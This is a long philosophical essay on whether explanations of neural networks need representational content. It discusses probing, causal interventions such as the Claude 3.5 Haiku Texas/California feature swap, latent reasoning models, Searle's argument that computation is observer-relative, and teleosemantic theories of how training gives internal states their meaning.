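Such a claim can also turn out to be false. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces and is then given shapes and arrows. If one of her internal states represents sameness, she should succeed as long as she can tell up arrows from down arrows. If she fails, the state represented sameness only within a limited domain, if at all. We could not predict how she would do with arrows from a record of her brain activity in the original trials alone.

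### Ramsey's job description

These arguments give us reasons to want parts with content, but they don't show that any part of a network has content. In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey argued that what a state does in the system must justify calling it a representation. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, describes this as a demand that a representation satisfy a certain "job description". Ramsey argues that mere detectors, which are states that respond reliably to some condition, don't satisfy it.

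When a visitor walks up the path to a house, a motion sensor closes a switch and an outdoor lamp comes on. "The switch closes when something warm moves nearby" explains the light as well as "the sensor represents the visitor" does, and the switch does nothing here that other switches don't do. Many findings about neural networks have the same form. For example, a neuron responds to curves, and its activity affects the next layer. If this were enough for representation, most switches would represent something.

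A street map works differently from the switch. A driver can use it to plan a route she has never taken, because the lines on the map are related to each other in the same way as the streets. If we explained her safe arrival without mentioning this match, we would leave out why the map was useful. So it matters whether a network's parts are more like the switch or more like the map, and we can't tell which from a list of the inputs they respond to.

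### Three tests

Harding takes three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and works out how one could test them in a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

In her hypothetical example, researchers have further trained BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The model wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb.

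*Information.* Let Z be a word's part of speech and h the activations in some layer. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the part of speech, measured in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If nouns and verbs are the only options and equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. Activations that settle the question leave no uncertainty and therefore carry 1 bit, while unrelated activations carry none. We can't calculate this directly for a large network, but we can train a probe to predict the part of speech and test it on new sentences. The probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy) is never smaller than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry a certain amount of information.

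To test for use, we reduce the information about part of speech, leave everything else as it was, and see whether BERT's judgments get worse. We don't know how the later layers read the activations, or whether they do, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention must make every plausible and successful probe for part of speech less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

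The judgments must also get worse in an expected way. In Harding's example, a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular and the model then gives each verb 50%, it was probably using that information. If the probability moves to "was" instead, the model may also do worse on the task, but we have probably damaged something else.

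To test for *misrepresentation*, we take the sentence that BERT rejected and change the activations so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT was misrepresenting the word as a verb, it should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If it doesn't, these activations were not the source of the error. BERT could still be misrepresenting the word in another layer, so we have to repeat the test for each component.

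In the handmade equality network, we can check all three conditions exactly. If x₃ and x₄ stand for facial expressions, then h₃ and h₄ are both zero exactly when the expressions match, and the second pair of inputs affects the output only through h₃ and h₄. Suppose both pairs match, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), but we set h₃ to 1. The network then treats the faces as different, and its output rises from 0 to 0.01, which is the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues give the same argument for the corresponding gate in the circuit.

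No ordinary input could produce this error, because h₃ + h₄ is always the exact difference between x₃ and x₄. When the network fails on (200, 0, 1, 0), both comparisons are correct, and the mistake arises when later units combine them. Changing what h₃ and h₄ represent about the faces would not be a correction, because it was already right. Describing what units represent therefore helps to locate the error, and it can support or rule out the claim that a given step misrepresents something.

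Not everyone accepts Harding's third condition, which concerns misrepresentation. She includes it so that misrepresentation can explain failures just as representation explains successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, so we can decide whether something is a representation without mentioning misrepresentation. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. If a state represents nouns only relative to a test of grammar, we would have to check again whether it represents them when the same model translates a sentence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), whose criteria include accuracy and use, finds the misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes.

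In most real cases, a state that meets the other conditions may indeed meet this one too. If a state is imperfectly correlated with a property and the system relies on it anyway, it will sometimes mislead the system. But the same is true of the lamp, whose sensor carries information about visitors, is used to light their way, and can be set off by a passing fox. The lamp passes all three tests relative to the task of lighting the path for people, so a defender of Ramsey's demand will say that the tests are too easy. Harding might not disagree, because she calls her criteria building blocks for a theory of representation rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. If a state passes them, though, saying that it represents a property at least means more than that the two are correlated.

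### Readable but unused

A probe establishes only the first condition, because the network may not use the information a researcher can decode. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* gives examples from brains and networks. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and how accurately a probe decodes a property doesn't reliably indicate how important that property is for the model's behaviour.

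To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, one could try deleting that information. *Iterative null-space projection* does this for linear probes. We train a probe, remove the directions it relies on from the activations, and repeat with a new probe until linear probes no longer succeed. If the network then performs worse, it seems to have been using that information.

We would need to know more to say that Harding's conditions are met. The procedure removes the information that linear probes can detect, but the later layers are not linear and might extract the property in another way. If performance stays the same, the model may still be using the property. If performance drops, we can't tell which property mattered, because the deleted directions may have carried information about several. Harding discusses how Yanai Elazar and colleagues controlled for this problem by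 comparing a projection of this kind with projection into a random subspace of the same dimension. She also recommends probing for other properties before and after the intervention. This can never cover every property, but checking many of them takes little effort.

Even a clean intervention on one part can mislead, because the size of the effect also depends on how the rest of the system responds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to it caused only temporary problems. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other circuits. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a disabled attention head, to a degree that depends on the input.

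A recent study shows that a readable pattern can leave much unexplained. Latent reasoning models do some of their reasoning in internal states, often called latent thoughts, instead of writing out the steps in words. Earlier researchers had found suggestive patterns in two such models. On tasks that require following links through a graph, the latent thoughts of a model called Coconut seemed to keep several paths open and gradually settle on the right one, as in a breadth-first search. On arithmetic problems, researchers could read the intermediate results from the latent thoughts of a model called CODI, as if from a scratchpad.

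Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small and compared them with controls. The most informative control followed the same training schedule as Coconut but used learned placeholder tokens in place of the latent thoughts that Coconut feeds back into itself. It showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, the researchers could read more of the expected intermediate results from this control than from CODI. The patterns were therefore not specific to the mechanisms that researchers had credited with producing them.

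Aswal and colleagues also removed the latent thoughts (or placeholders) when testing the models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after removing them.

| Model | Graph task | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Placeholder control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with irregular training schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
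| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph task, Coconut did almost as well without the latent thoughts that had seemed to contain its search. It might still use them when they are present and solve the problem another way when they are missing. To check this, the researchers ran each model on a different problem and restored the internal states from the original problem at selected positions. On the graph task, restoring the latent thoughts brought back none of the original behaviour, whereas restoring the states at the prompt brought back a lot of it. On this evidence, the search could be read from the latent thoughts but had no detectable influence on the answer.

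Arithmetic was different. Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% without latent thoughts, and restoring all of them together was the most effective way to recover its original behaviour. The model evidently used *something* in these states. But this doesn't confirm that it used them as a scratchpad, because the researchers removed or restored whole states and not just the intermediate results that they could read there. To satisfy Harding's second condition, they would have to change one of these numbers, leave other information intact, and find that the final answer changed as the arithmetic requires. (The version with an irregular schedule did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, so using an internal state doesn't always help.)

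### Dallas with and without the labels

The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to what Harding asks for. The texts used to label the "Texas" features are evidence that those features carry information about Texas, and the model's answer of "Sacramento" after they were swapped for "California" features is evidence that the model uses that information. This answer is more convincing than a drop in accuracy, because damaging the model could have produced many different wrong answers, and the swap produced the one expected from the labels.

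The replacement also produces a kind of misrepresentation, since the model answers as though Dallas were in California, but the researchers caused this error. Harding's third test would start from an error the model made on its own. In the imagined "Oklahoma City" case, suppose that replacing the "Oklahoma" group with the "Texas" group changed the answer to "Austin". We could then say that the model went wrong in the step from the city to the state, not in the step from the state to the capital.

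The result also partly meets Ramsey's demand. Given a different state in the same position, the later stages produced that state's capital, whereas a switch has only one effect when it closes. The two groups of features were therefore related to the two answers as the two states are to their capitals. This is a little like a map, but it covers only two states. The hand-sorted groups and the shortcut that skips "Texas" are further reasons for caution.

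Someone who doubts that content explains anything can accept all of these results. The "California" features led to "Sacramento" because they had certain numerical values and the network multiplied them by certain weights. The same values and weights would have led to the same output even if California had never existed. The physical state causes the output, and the label has no influence on it. This seems right about causation, as it did for the equality network.

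Given the labels, anyone who knows the capital of California could have predicted "Sacramento" before seeing it. Without them, one would have to carry out the intervention or calculate its effects from billions of weights. Richmond's account of representation in neuroscience explains how labels can help in this way. He argues that describing a system in representational terms lets us project the structure of one domain onto another. When neuroscientists say that a brain area represents faces, they use the relation between an object's visible features and its being a face as a model of what the brain does. They can then look for processes that would take the brain from the features to the face. Richmond writes that "we use the environment to model the brain". The researchers in the Dallas example similarly used geography to model a neural network.

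Richmond thinks that, as with computation, we can understand such explanations without first defining the property they seem to attribute. A sceptic about content could therefore keep using the labels to find causal models and still say that only those models are explanatory.

The sceptic would have to explain why geography predicts what happens in the network, but this isn't hard. People wrote many sentences about Dallas, Texas and Austin, the training data included some of them, and training adjusted the weights until the network's outputs agreed with them. This explanation mentions the places without assigning content to any internal state. It also shows that the predictions don't succeed by coincidence, which a list of activations does not show.

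### Predicting when an answer will be right

If the argument from coverage is right, claims about internal variables should help with unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct without knowing the right answer, using five tasks and mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

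In one task, the model says whether an item's price lies between two amounts. Earlier work had proposed an algorithm for this task and confirmed by intervention that the model followed it. Huang and colleagues found the algorithm's intermediate variable in the model's activations with the same method that researchers had used for the trained equality networks. In the simplest version of their procedure, they then did the following for each new question:

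1. They ran the model on the question and recorded its answer and the value of the intermediate variable.
2. They transplanted this value into the model's runs on other questions that it was known to have answered correctly, and left the rest of those runs unchanged.
3. They checked how often the transplant produced the answer that the model had given to the new question.

If *k* is the number of transplants, the score for the new question is

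score = (number of transplants that give the same answer) / k.

A high score means that the variable determines the answer fairly independently of the rest of the prompt, as it should if the model is following the algorithm. The researchers took a high score as a sign that the answer was correct. When an algorithm had several variables, they checked each one separately against the algorithm's predictions.

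For comparison, they used the model's confidence in its own answer and a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. They then changed details that should not matter. For example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, which reduced the model's accuracy on the price task from 96% to 91%. In another task, where the model reads about two people and has to work out which of them received something, they changed the language of the names.

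The table shows how well each method separated correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by AUC-ROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices in lira | Names, familiar | Names in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
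| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Transplants of internal variables | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best of these methods on familiar prices but not much better than chance on prices in lira. It must have relied on something that accompanied correct answers in the original prompts but not in the new ones. The transplants lost much less accuracy. They gave the best predictions on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar input and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

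The method depends on knowing the right algorithm. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra, which share little except their format. On its familiar questions, the transplants scored 0.785, lower than the model's confidence at 0.810. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because they had a very incomplete account of how the model answers such questions. They also found that some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted success only weakly. The model probably computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Finding the right location in the network was also not enough, since a probe restricted to the causal variables of the price task scored only 0.693 when prices were in lira.

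The sceptic's reply applies here too. After locating the variables, the researchers calculated the scores by moving activations and comparing outputs. The scores would have been the same if they had called the variable "number 17" instead of "the price is within the range". The experiment therefore supports the claim that causally relevant variables help predict success, but it doesn't show that their content helps.

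The experiment does rely on content elsewhere. A lira sign and a dollar sign are different inputs to the network, and nothing in its weights determines that it *ought* to treat them alike. The researchers expected the algorithm to carry over because the question has the same structure in either currency, and they used its meaning to decide which answers were correct. Geiger and colleagues interpret the result similarly, saying that the model succeeds when it matches the new input to a template it already has. Whether something is a new instance of the same task depends on what the task is about, so we can't state the generalisation we want to explain in terms of activations alone.

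This leaves the intermediate variable uninterpreted, which may be enough for predicting how often the model will be right. But to explain why the model got a particular question in lira wrong, we have to connect the variable with a step in the task. If we know only that variable 17 had an unusual value, we can't tell whether the model misread the price or read it correctly and misapplied the limits.

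### How much of this the sceptic can replace

The sceptic is right that a true and complete causal account doesn't need content. None of the experiments reveals a causal step that would be missing if we deleted the labels, and it's difficult to see how one could, because interventions act directly only on the parts that carry content. If content made a separate causal contribution, we could change the output by changing content alone, while every activation and weight stayed the same, but the program that runs the network doesn't allow this.

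People may still need labels to find and use an account of the mechanism. Researchers used labels to find the "California" group and predict its effects. Similarly, Huang and colleagues note that researchers typically propose high-level algorithms based on what they already know about a task. The sceptic's reply doesn't refute this, since a label with no causal role can still be the only practical way for a person to find the relevant cause. But the need may not be permanent. Some recent work tries to automate the search for algorithms, and if it succeeds, researchers might find more of the causal structure first and interpret it later, or not at all.

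The hardest case is explaining success, error and generalisation. Richmond gives errors a modest role. When someone sees a face in an electrical outlet, calling this a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern neuroscientists mainly want to model, our success in recognising faces. They can ignore it, as they would mistakes due to tiredness, or study it if it reveals something about the mechanism. What counts as an error therefore depends partly on what the modeller is trying to capture.

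This may describe much of neuroscience, but it's less convincing for the Dallas example. Austin is the capital of Texas whatever a researcher is interested in, and a model that answers "Oklahoma City" has made a mistake even if she only wants to study that mistake. On Harding's account, a state is an incorrect representation if it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property that it lacks, and this counts as incorrect because the resulting behaviour is incorrect. Richmond could answer that someone still has to decide whether the task is to name capitals or, for example, to produce plausible continuations. This decision isn't trivial for a language model, because its designers trained it on more than one objective.

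Suppose the task is settled, and the sceptic tries to explain the mistake about Oklahoma without saying that anything represents anything. The sceptic might say that this group of features is normally active when the prompt mentions a city in Oklahoma, that the later layers normally respond by promoting that state's capital, and that the group was active this time although the prompt mentioned Dallas, which is in Texas. This is a good explanation because it identifies the step that failed and suggests an intervention that would correct it.

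The sceptic's reply also contains nearly everything that "the group represents Oklahoma, and here it misrepresented the state that Dallas is in" was meant to convey. It avoids the word "represents" but keeps the relation between an internal state and something outside the network, and the standard by which that internal state was wrong. If we remove these too, we can still explain why the output was "Oklahoma City", but not what was wrong with it. So in this third sense of "needed", the explanation still needs the relation to the task and the world, but not necessarily the vocabulary of representation. Those who think that networks really do have representations will say that content consists in this relation. The sceptic will say that the relation depends on which task and "normal" conditions the researchers chose, and that a different choice would have given the same activations a different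 content.

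## Is the meaning in the network or in the observer?

If the sceptic is right that content depends on the researchers' choice of task and "normal" conditions, that content belongs to their description and not to the network. The philosopher John Searle goes further and argues that observers supply the symbols as well as their meaning, so a physical system doesn't compute anything until somebody interprets it.

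### Searle's argument

Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address that he first published in 1990, starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that moves along a tape one square at a time and rewrites 0s and 1s according to a program. If we open a real computer, we find no tape and no 0s or 1s, only things that we can treat as 0s and 1s. The argument then goes as follows:

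1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. No physical property makes something a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol. A 1 could be a voltage, the position of a cog or the presence of water in a pipe.
3. So something is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one.
4. So a system computes only relative to someone, too. People assign computation to physical systems and don't discover it there.

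Searle supports the second step by comparing computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but nobody claims that we could make one out of pigeons, because we define it by its physical effects. We define computers by their symbols, and philosophers have imagined making them out of pigeons, or out of cats, mice and cheese. Searle infers that "The brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, and so isn't even false, because no fact about the brain could make it true.

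This argument differs from Searle's Chinese room argument from 1980. In the Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and gives good answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that symbols and rules are not enough for meaning. He was assuming that computers at least manipulate symbols. He later withdrew this assumption, arguing that a computer's physics doesn't determine what its symbols are, just as the symbols don't determine what they mean. Connecting the symbols to the world through a camera might therefore answer the Chinese room argument, but it wouldn't answer the later one.

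Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam used a similar argument. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states. But he thought the main problem would remain, because someone would still have to assign the symbols.

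### Relative to what?

Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" in too many ways. "Syntax is not intrinsic to physics" can mean that the physical facts don't determine the syntax, that we can't define syntax in physical terms, or that syntax isn't real, and these claims are not equivalent. Symbols can be made of many different materials, which is a good reason to think that we can't define them physically, but Searle concludes that they exist only relative to an observer. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, gives the example of the heart. As far as we know, we can't reduce biological functions to purely physical properties, but hearts pump blood whether or not anyone regards them as pumps.

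Endicott also objects to considering the wall at a single moment, and says we should ask how a system's parts are disposed to affect one another over time. If an interpretation keeps making sense of the system's behaviour and its fit with its environment as the system runs, we have empirical evidence for that interpretation. Endicott concludes that realists about computation needn't worry until Searle gives more support for his premises.

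Even if computation is relative to something, it may not be relative to an observer. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her speed depends on the frame of reference, but both speeds would be facts even if nobody had measured them. We can similarly think of computation as a relation among a physical system, a program and a mapping between their states. The handmade equality network matches the XNOR circuit under a certain alignment map, and would do so even if nobody had thought of that map. An observer only chooses which map to mention. But the wall may also match WordStar under some very contrived map, so we still need a reason to take some maps more seriously than others.

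Preston thinks Searle is right that a device is a computer only if somebody has at some point assigned 0 to one kind of electrical state and 1 to another, although merely observing the device doesn't make it a computer. They could equally well have made the opposite assignment, and Preston finds nothing like this in physics, chemistry or biology. Once they have made the assignment, the question of whether the device is a computer has an objective answer, just like the question of whether a piece of paper is money.

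This account fits the hardware of a neural network better than its features. Engineers decided which electrical states would stand for which numbers, so it is a historical fact that the chip adds and multiplies. Nobody had made such a decision about the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku before Lindsey and colleagues labelled them, and the model was already answering questions about capitals. If computation requires a prior assignment, the model literally multiplies numbers but doesn't literally look up the capital of a state. Preston accepts saying that natural systems "compute" as long as we don't claim to have discovered in them the same activity that our machines perform. He would presumably say the same about features that nobody designed.

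### One gate, two operations

The choice of labels can also affect which operation a device performs. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) discusses an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak, an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise.

| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 5 V means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
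| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If 5 volts means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so this is an AND gate. If 5 volts means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate. By convention the higher voltage usually stands for 1, but nothing in the gate requires this. Sprevak concludes that we can't say which computation is taking place until we know what the voltages represent, even if they represent nothing more than 0 and 1.

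Dewhurst accepts the example but rejects the conclusion. Consider the mirror image of this gate, which gives 0 volts if both inputs are at 0 volts and otherwise gives 5 volts. It can also be read as either an AND gate or an OR gate. But if we apply 0 volts to one input of each gate and 5 volts to the other, Sprevak's gate gives 0 volts and its mirror image gives 5, so we can tell them apart without deciding what any voltage means. For Dewhurst, the computation is just this pattern of voltages, and "AND" and "OR" are descriptions that we add. He admits that it sounds odd to say that a gate's computation is a physical fact while its logic depends on us.

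An example from Oron Shagrir poses a bigger problem. His gate distinguishes three voltage levels: low (0 to 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). The order of the inputs doesn't affect the output.

| Inputs | Output | If only low means 0 | If only high means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
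| middle, middle | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| middle, high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

We get an OR gate if we group the middle level with high, and an AND gate if we group it with low. High means 1 in both cases, so the difference comes only from where we put the boundary between the two classes. The gate's behaviour is compatible with either boundary.

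Dewhurst replies that we shouldn't reduce the three levels to two, because the table of voltages already gives a complete account of what the gate does. On this view, a machine with two levels and a machine with three carry out different computations, even if people use both for the same additions. In the extreme case, no two physical systems would carry out the same computation. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and suggests we might let the relevant experts decide which physical differences count. He concedes that this brings back some dependence on observers, though no more than in other sciences.

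The extreme version would be hard to accept for neural networks. Two networks that start training from different weights will almost certainly end with different weights, but we still want to be able to discover that both learned to compare the pairs and then compare the results.

### Relabelling "same" and "different"

In the handmade equality network, we let B₁ = 1 mean that the first two inputs are the same, and B₂ = 1 mean that the second two are. Suppose we now let 1 mean "different" in both cases. We replace B₁ with 1 − B₁ and B₂ with 1 − B₂, and the last gate still works:

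XNOR(1 − B₁, 1 − B₂) = XNOR(B₁, B₂).

The last gate only checks whether its two inputs are equal, so flipping both doesn't change its output. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, the values change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0, and the gate still gives 0. The first two gates change from XNOR to XOR, because they now give 1 when their inputs differ. If we relabel only B₁, the last gate has to become an XOR gate as well. Each of these circuits predicts the effects of every transplant, so we can't use transplants to determine whether 1 "really" means sameness or difference. In all of them, however, the variable distinguishes matching pairs from pairs that don't match.

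We are much less free in how we sort the network's states. On binary inputs, h₁ and h₂ can take the values (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The circuit puts (0, 0) in one class and the other two states in another. Suppose we group (0, 0) with (0, 1) instead, so the variable records whether x₁ is larger than x₂. When the second pair matches, (0, 0) leads to an output of 0 and (0, 1) leads to an output of 0.01. These two states are in the same class but have different effects, so no gate could calculate the output from the classes. We can therefore reject this grouping without naming the classes.

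We could also keep all three states separate, and the model would still predict correctly. But the later units in the equality network respond only to the sum h₁ + h₂, so they treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) alike. On binary inputs, this gives us a reason to group those two states and separate them from the third, since that grouping keeps every distinction that affects the output and no others. Shagrir's gate, by contrast, responds differently to each of its three levels.

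### How far this answers Searle

Searle could accept all of this. He allows that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain that matches a program, and denies only that this would be discovering a computation. On his view, the equality network's sorting of states would be a physical fact, and "XNOR" would be our description of it. Most of what an interpretability researcher wants to say about the mechanism would still hold, because interventions test the pattern whether or not we call it a computation.

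Searle also argues that patterns of this kind explain nothing, which would be more damaging. A word processor simulates a typewriter, he points out, yet nobody thinks that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. But typewriters and word processors have little in common in how they get from a keypress to a finished page. The XNOR circuit matches the equality network internally as well as in behaviour, since altering the first comparison changes the output as the circuit predicts. Searle's comparison is a fair objection to theories that rely on matching behaviour alone, but it doesn't apply here.

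His argument about meaning is stronger. How the network sorts its states doesn't determine whether they are about faces or wall switches. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, then derive the content of a variable such as B₂ from its causal place between them. This explains how content could spread through a network but not how it got there. A language model's inputs are words, whose meaning does depend on people. But it depends on everyone who speaks the language, and a researcher studying the model can't change it.

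In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst thinks that representation, not computation, introduces dependence on an observer. He adapts Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine designed for American quarters. The machine also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight, and either coin triggers the same internal state. Whether this state represents a quarter or a quarter-balboa depends on such things as which country the machine is in and which coins it usually receives. Dewhurst concludes that the state's content is relative to an external observer.

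This conclusion doesn't follow. The example shows that the content isn't in the machine *alone*, but the content could still consist in the machine's relations to its surroundings or its past. These relations don't depend on an observer, just as the machine's being in Panama and the coins people put into it don't depend on who is looking.

### Does training give a network's states their content?

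Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander argue that what a state represents depends on its history. On their teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating or responding to, and natural selection gave it that function because earlier states of the same kind were useful.

These theories also explain how a response can be a mistake, which was the problem with the neuron that responds to both faces and outlets that look like faces. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the problem to Jerry Fodor and give the example of a brain state caused by dogs but sometimes also by a horse in poor light. On a teleosemantic theory, the state represents dogs because responding to dogs made it useful, so its response to the horse is an error.

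Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as from evolution, so his account seems to fit the training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has no evolutionary ancestors. When a model learns to predict text, its loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the activity behind the "Texas" features raises the probability of "Austin" from 0.2 to 0.8 in a sentence where "Austin" is correct, the loss falls from about 1.61 to 0.22, and training tends to preserve the weights responsible.

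This gives us an answer to the sceptic. In the imagined mistake, the "Oklahoma" features were active on a prompt about Dallas. During training, such activity would usually have increased the loss, so that isn't why training preserved these features. Their training history, not the researcher, would then determine which conditions are normal.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes two stages of training by what they select for. Pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever word comes next in the training text. If most of those texts wrongly named Sydney as the capital of Australia, pre-training would reward "Sydney", and the part of the model that promoted this answer would be doing what it had been selected to do. Fine-tuning, in contrast, tends to work against false or incoherent outputs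 *because* they are false or incoherent. The "Texas" features may therefore have only the function of tracking certain words after pre-training and acquire a function that concerns the actual state during fine-tuning, a difference that the one-word label doesn't show.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different difficulty. Selection can explain why a state has one content and not another if other parts of the system already use the state in an organised way, but it doesn't explain how a system without representations comes to have any. At the start of training, a network's later layers have no organised use for what the earlier layers produce, and training changes both at once. A teleosemantic theory may explain what "Texas" means in the finished model but not when it began to mean anything. The paper presents this as a limit on such theories, not a refutation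 of them.

If these theories are right, no intervention on a network can establish what its parts represent, which interpretability researchers may find awkward. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact duplicate of a human being, called Swampman. On a classical teleosemantic theory, none of Swampman's states represents anything, because they have no history. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first but thinks he could acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the resulting model would answer "Austin", and "Sacramento" after the swap, but its states would represent nothing, at least until it learned something. Researchers could not use interventions to distinguish this copy from the original, because both would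 respond identically to all of them.

Everyone could also agree on a label and be wrong. Researchers now often have a language model label a feature by showing it passages on which the feature is active. This method faces Fodor's problem, because the passages show what causes the activity but not which of those causes made the feature useful in training. A human labeller has the same difficulty. To check the label, either would need to know about the training data and what the later layers do with the feature.

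Comparing networks might show what their states represent without appeal to their history. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that, as models improve, they increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, even if one model works on images and another on text. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) attributes this to the models all learning to approximate a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that a shared structure doesn't fix content. If two networks both place dogs close to wolves, their states could still represent the animals, the way they look or the words for them. Larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Landau and Keren report that when Gröger and colleagues (2026) controlled for this, many of the similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

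### Codes for the experimenter

The neuroscientist Romain Brette comes closer to Searle. He argues that neural codes are typically codes for the experimenter. To find out what a neuron encodes, researchers vary one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and record how the neuron responds. They can then work backwards from the response to the angle because they know both. The brain never receives the angle separately from the neural response, so it can't match the two in this way.

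The code may also depend on conditions that only the experimenter knows. Suppose that a neuron's activation is

a = s × c,

where s is how close a line is to vertical, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is the contrast of the image. If the experimenter keeps c at 1, then a = 0.5 means that s = 0.5. But in an image with a contrast of 0.5, the same activation means that the line is exactly vertical. The experimenter can correct for this because she set the contrast. Later neurons can correct for it only if they get the contrast from somewhere else, in which case this neuron doesn't encode the angle by itself.

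Brette's criticism applies to any feature label that rests only on a sample of texts. The label "Texas" would then be a key for people reading the diagram, even if a language model wrote it. The swap in the Dallas experiment is some defence against this criticism, because it suggests that the later layers rely on something like the same key. Brette also complains that talk of codes misrepresents the brain's continuous interaction with the world as a one-way chain. This is less of a problem for a transformer, because its layers run in a fixed order for each token.

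### Everyday content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks a theory of how a system works should specify which mathematical function the system computes. On her view, the everyday content of a label such as "Texas" is a *gloss* that theorists add to connect the mathematics with what they wanted to explain. The label can be useful and well chosen without being part of the theory.

One of her examples is David Marr's theory of vision. Some early stages of vision smooth an image and find where its brightness changes sharply, and the mathematics of these stages involves only brightness. We say that they represent edges because, in our surroundings, sharp changes in brightness usually occur at the edges of objects. Somewhere with very different light, the same cells would compute the same function, but we might say they represent shadows.

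If Egan is right, we should judge the label "Texas" by how well it helps a particular reader. Someone studying the model's geography may want "Texas", while someone studying its training data may prefer "Texan news reports". Either label would be bad if the features were active on other things, but neither could be the features' one true content. Anyone who asks a language model to label features should therefore tell it what the labels are for. Egan's view suits neural networks in one respect, because we know their mathematics exactly. But this also limits how much the view helps, since much of what interpretability researchers are still looking for is what Egan would call a gloss.

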